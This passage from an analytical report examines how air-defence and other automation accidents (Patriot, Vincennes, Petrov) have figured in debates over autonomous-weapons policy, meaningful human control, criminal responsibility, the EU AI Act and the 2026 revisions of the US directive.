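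By 2016 Scharre was using the shootdowns as his main examples of how such weapons fail. CNAS, the think tank where he worked, then published Hawley's memoir and introduced the shootdowns as the product of "a complex mix of human and machine failures" (CNAS, 2017). Scharre probably knew something about them in 2012, but what he wrote four years later doesn't establish why he drafted the directive. The directive itself doesn't cite the shootdowns, and even a citation would be only the weakest grade of evidence that they influenced it.

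Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon's office for policy on emerging capabilities, gave reporters an explanation for the 2023 revision of the directive that did not involve accidents. He said the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. "The release here was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy," Breaking Defense (2023) quotes him as saying. The original directive's expiry date of 21 November 2022 supports his account.

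### From a proposed ban to "meaningful human control"

Two days before the Pentagon issued the 2012 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It argued that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack was proportionate, that they would lack compassion, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did. The Patriot shootdowns have little bearing on most of these arguments, which are about law and future machines. For example, we can't judge from a computer mistaking a jet for a missile whether a robot could recognise a soldier trying to surrender.

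The accidents are more relevant to how the report defined fully autonomous weapons. The report included weapons with a human on the loop if supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. The F/A-18 shootdown shows how this can happen. The tactical director had the authority to stop the launch, but he did not know that he was starting one.

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, began to promote *meaningful human control*, the idea that people should have enough information, time and power to decide each use of force. The phrase spread quickly through the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that began the next year, partly because governments that disagreed about a ban could all support some kind of control. They still disagree about which adjective to use. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British defence policy refers both to "appropriate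 human oversight" and to "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The United States has kept its own phrase about human judgement.

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revised American directive had much the same shortcomings as the old one. It asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit the waivers officials can request in cases of urgent military need. It also called again for a treaty.

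The accidents show why campaigners wanted a stronger term than "human control". People decided to fire on both the Tornado and Flight 655, so both shootdowns would have satisfied a rule that required only human control.

### Did air defence empty the phrase of meaning?

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, is the most thorough attempt to connect the accidents with this demand. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined several disasters, including the shootdown of Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They concluded that decades of automation had turned operators into supervisors with too little time and understanding to question the machine, and that governments had come to accept this as normal without much public debate. If diplomats defined "meaningful" control by existing practice,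 the definition would permit the kind of limited supervision that campaigners wanted to prevent.

Bode and Watts asked that operators understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's conclusions instead of over-trusting them. They gave the accidents as a reason for these conditions, so their work is moderate evidence that the accidents influenced the debate.

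The Patriot cases support the argument well. The tactical director did not understand the system's settings, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had no independent way to check its classification. The Vincennes case supports only part of the argument. The ship's crew misunderstood the situation, but they identified the aircraft and fired the missiles themselves, so they were not passive supervisors. The case is better evidence that a busy crew can lose track of events than that automation leaves a crew with nothing to do.

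A list of automated features also cannot show how much control crews give up in practice, since the Army changed how far it relied on Patriot's automatic mode. Bode and Watts's warning about precedent is better supported. The exemption in the American directive treated an established use of automation as a reason for less review, which is roughly what they feared. Scharre notes that the 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend a base from another location. The old rule had kept people close enough to switch off a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

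### When approval is not enough

CNA drew a different conclusion from military experience. Its 2018 paper criticised the belief, widespread in the UN talks, that having a person make the final decision to fire would remedy the risks of autonomy. The paper described cases in which human approval did not protect people because the human misidentified them. American forces in Afghanistan mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

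CNA also lists Patriot's destruction of the F/A-18 as an example of fallible human judgement, while other writers cite it as a machine firing by itself. Both descriptions have some basis, since a person gave a mistaken order and the system then fired without anyone approving that shot. But the case illustrates CNA's main point poorly, because nobody looked at the target and wrongly decided to shoot, as the sniper did. A person asked to approve the shot might have stopped it, and the Army later began requiring such approval.

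CNA's figure of 17 per cent for the 2003 invasion is the share of all American casualties that came from friendly fire, most of it unrelated to air defence. It is easy to confuse with Hawley's 18 per cent, which is the fratricide rate for Patriot engagements.

CNA proposed moving human judgement to an earlier stage instead. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan studied what normal civilian life looked like in an area before planning an operation there, so soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, apparently without making the missions less effective. Other things about the war also changed in those years, so the new procedures may not explain the whole decline. But the argument fits the Patriot case very well. The best opportunities to save the Tornado came before the Patriot crew saw anything on their screen, when somebody could have narrowed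 the computer's criteria, loaded the missing identification codes or planned a return route that avoided the battery.

The final approval can still be useful, but a government that checks only whether a person pressed the button won't learn whether the approval prevents more mistakes than it causes.

### Who is responsible when an operator follows a machine

Lawyers have used the Tornado case to ask whom a court could punish for such a mistake. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, opens with Petrov, who doubted his machine, and the Patriot crew, who trusted theirs. He then asks what would have followed if the aircraft had been civilian. The change is necessary because the law protecting civilians from attack does not cover a British warplane shot down by its allies.

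The difficulty is that the statute of the International Criminal Court defines the war crime of attacking civilians as an intentional attack on them. An operator who sincerely believes the computer's report of an incoming missile intends to destroy a missile, not to attack civilians. Coco worries that automation bias could therefore remove the intent that a prosecutor has to prove. The more completely an operator trusts the machine, the harder that operator is to convict. An operator who notices the machine's error and lets the attack go ahead is in a much worse legal position.

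Courts differ on the mental state they require for guilt. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for a similar crime. Under that standard, an operator who fired without checking, knowing that the system often misclassified airliners, might be guilty. The Patriot crew would probably not have been guilty, because the Army had trained them to trust the system and had not told them about its known errors.

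Coco's versions of both stories differ somewhat from the record. He describes Petrov as the officer "in charge of the response", who decided not to answer with armed force, but Petrov could only report his assessment. Coco also writes that the Patriot crew chose to trust the machine when circumstances called for caution, though the crew could see so little that it is hard to say what those circumstances were. This second difference matters legally because a court could consider the crew reckless if it accepted that they had ignored warning signs, whereas a crew with no such signs made an honest mistake.

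The Vincennes destroyed a civilian aircraft in 1988, so Coco did not need to imagine a warship or battery doing so, although the ship's crew were not deferring to a computer. No court tried any of them. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars without admitting liability. A claim against a state does not require proof that any one person meant to kill civilians, so it can succeed where a prosecution would fail. Such a claim also gives the state that bought the weapon a financial reason to improve it.

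The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite injustice, in which operators take too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Its main cases are Three Mile Island, the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018. None of the four accidents in this report shaped the argument, but readers can test it on them.

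The idea that operators are blamed for a system's failures fits the F/A-18 shootdown well. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, but its public summary included no comparable criticism of the engineers and commanders who had left him with a confusing system. The idea only partly fits the Vincennes case. The inquiry praised Aegis and attributed the errors to the crew, but the Pentagon did not punish the captain, and Crowe put most of the responsibility on Iran. British and American investigators also found no negligence by the crew that fired on the Tornado. Petrov's reprimand may be the best example. If he was right that investigators wanted a scapegoat, he was blamed for a machine's error even though he had caught it.

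Coco and Elish describe two parts of the same problem, in which a criminal court may find nobody guilty while an army or a newspaper quickly blames the person nearest the controls. Coco recommends changing laws, organisations and equipment to make over-trust less likely, and Elish's argument points to the same remedy.

### The EU's clause on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is one of the few laws to use the psychologists' term "automation bias". Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

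The EU AI Act does not cite the Patriot shootdowns or the other accidents. The term "automation bias" came from research on cockpit automation, and by 2024 it was common in writing on medicine, policing and welfare decisions. Lawmakers therefore had plenty of reasons to worry about it even if they knew nothing about air defence.

The clause would not have applied to the four systems. The Act excludes military uses, which rules out Aegis, Patriot and Oko. The Therac-25 was a medical device, but its software followed rules that its programmer had written, and the Act's preamble excludes such software. A modern radiotherapy machine that uses a trained model to plan or deliver treatment could well fall under the Act.

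Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error, so awareness is a modest remedy. The Act goes further for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. In most cases, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But both can make the same mistake if they look at the same faulty match.

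### Promises about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American account of the meeting does not mention Petrov or any false alarm. People who write about the pledge often illustrate it with the 1983 Petrov story, but that does not show that either government had the story in mind.

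The Lima pledge also does not cover Petrov's job, which was to assess warnings. A government could replace every officer in Petrov's position with a computer and still keep the pledge, as long as a person gave the final order. That person might then have no evidence of an attack other than the computer's assessment.

The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 is wider than the 2024 wording. It promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover an officer who checks a warning. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year. If the lesson of 1983 is that somebody with knowledge from outside the machine should examine its report, the 2022 wording protects that person's role, which the 2024 wording leaves out.

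The Lima pledge is a much better answer to the Soviet proposal to have a reserve command post issue launch orders automatically, which would have taken the decision itself away from people.

### Patriot and Aegis in the arguments of 2026

The American directive is again under revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No accident prompted the memorandum, whose stated aims were to keep up with AI and, in words quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

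Gallego wrote to the Pentagon to warn against shorter testing and weaker human judgement, and asked how it would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians in host countries. The Patriot missile system killed American and allied service members in 2003, so it is fair to ask his question about any faster procedure. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate panel approved its own rules in July.

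Part of the dispute is about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants a larger change, which would treat the software linking sensors, commanders and weapons as a weapon system itself. The Vincennes case gives some support to that proposal, although it involved no AI. The ship's missiles worked as intended, and the errors arose in the displays, transponder panel and conversations that the captain relied on to identify his target. Rules that cover only whether a missile picks its own target would not address any of these errors.

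Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cited Patriot and Aegis directly in a policy paper of April 2026. The paper acknowledged that such systems had produced "tragic accidents", but used them mainly as a contrast with trained models. It argued that engineers could work out afterwards why a rule-based system had failed, whereas a trained model may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike its training data. The accidents serve here only as an illustration, the weakest grade of influence. The paper also slightly overstates how explainable the older systems' failures were. Investigators could identify the criteria that matched the Tornado to a missile, but the public explanation for the false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 still relies partly on informed guesswork.

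The group's main proposal is that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react quickly. The old accidents suggest that five seconds is far too short to do much good by itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute to consider the Tornado, twelve times the proposed minimum, and the Vincennes crew had nearly four minutes from the first report of an F-14. They lacked reliable information, or the attention to use it. Five seconds might have helped in the F/A-18 case if the tactical director had been warned that a launch was coming, but the proposal exempts systems like Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles.

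The same paper also recommends, less prominently, that companies be required to disclose the known ways an AI system fails before the Pentagon awards a contract. This recommendation fits the Patriot case better. Testers had seen Patriot mistake aircraft for missiles before the war, and a written list of such failures could have warned its crews if the Army had included it in their training.
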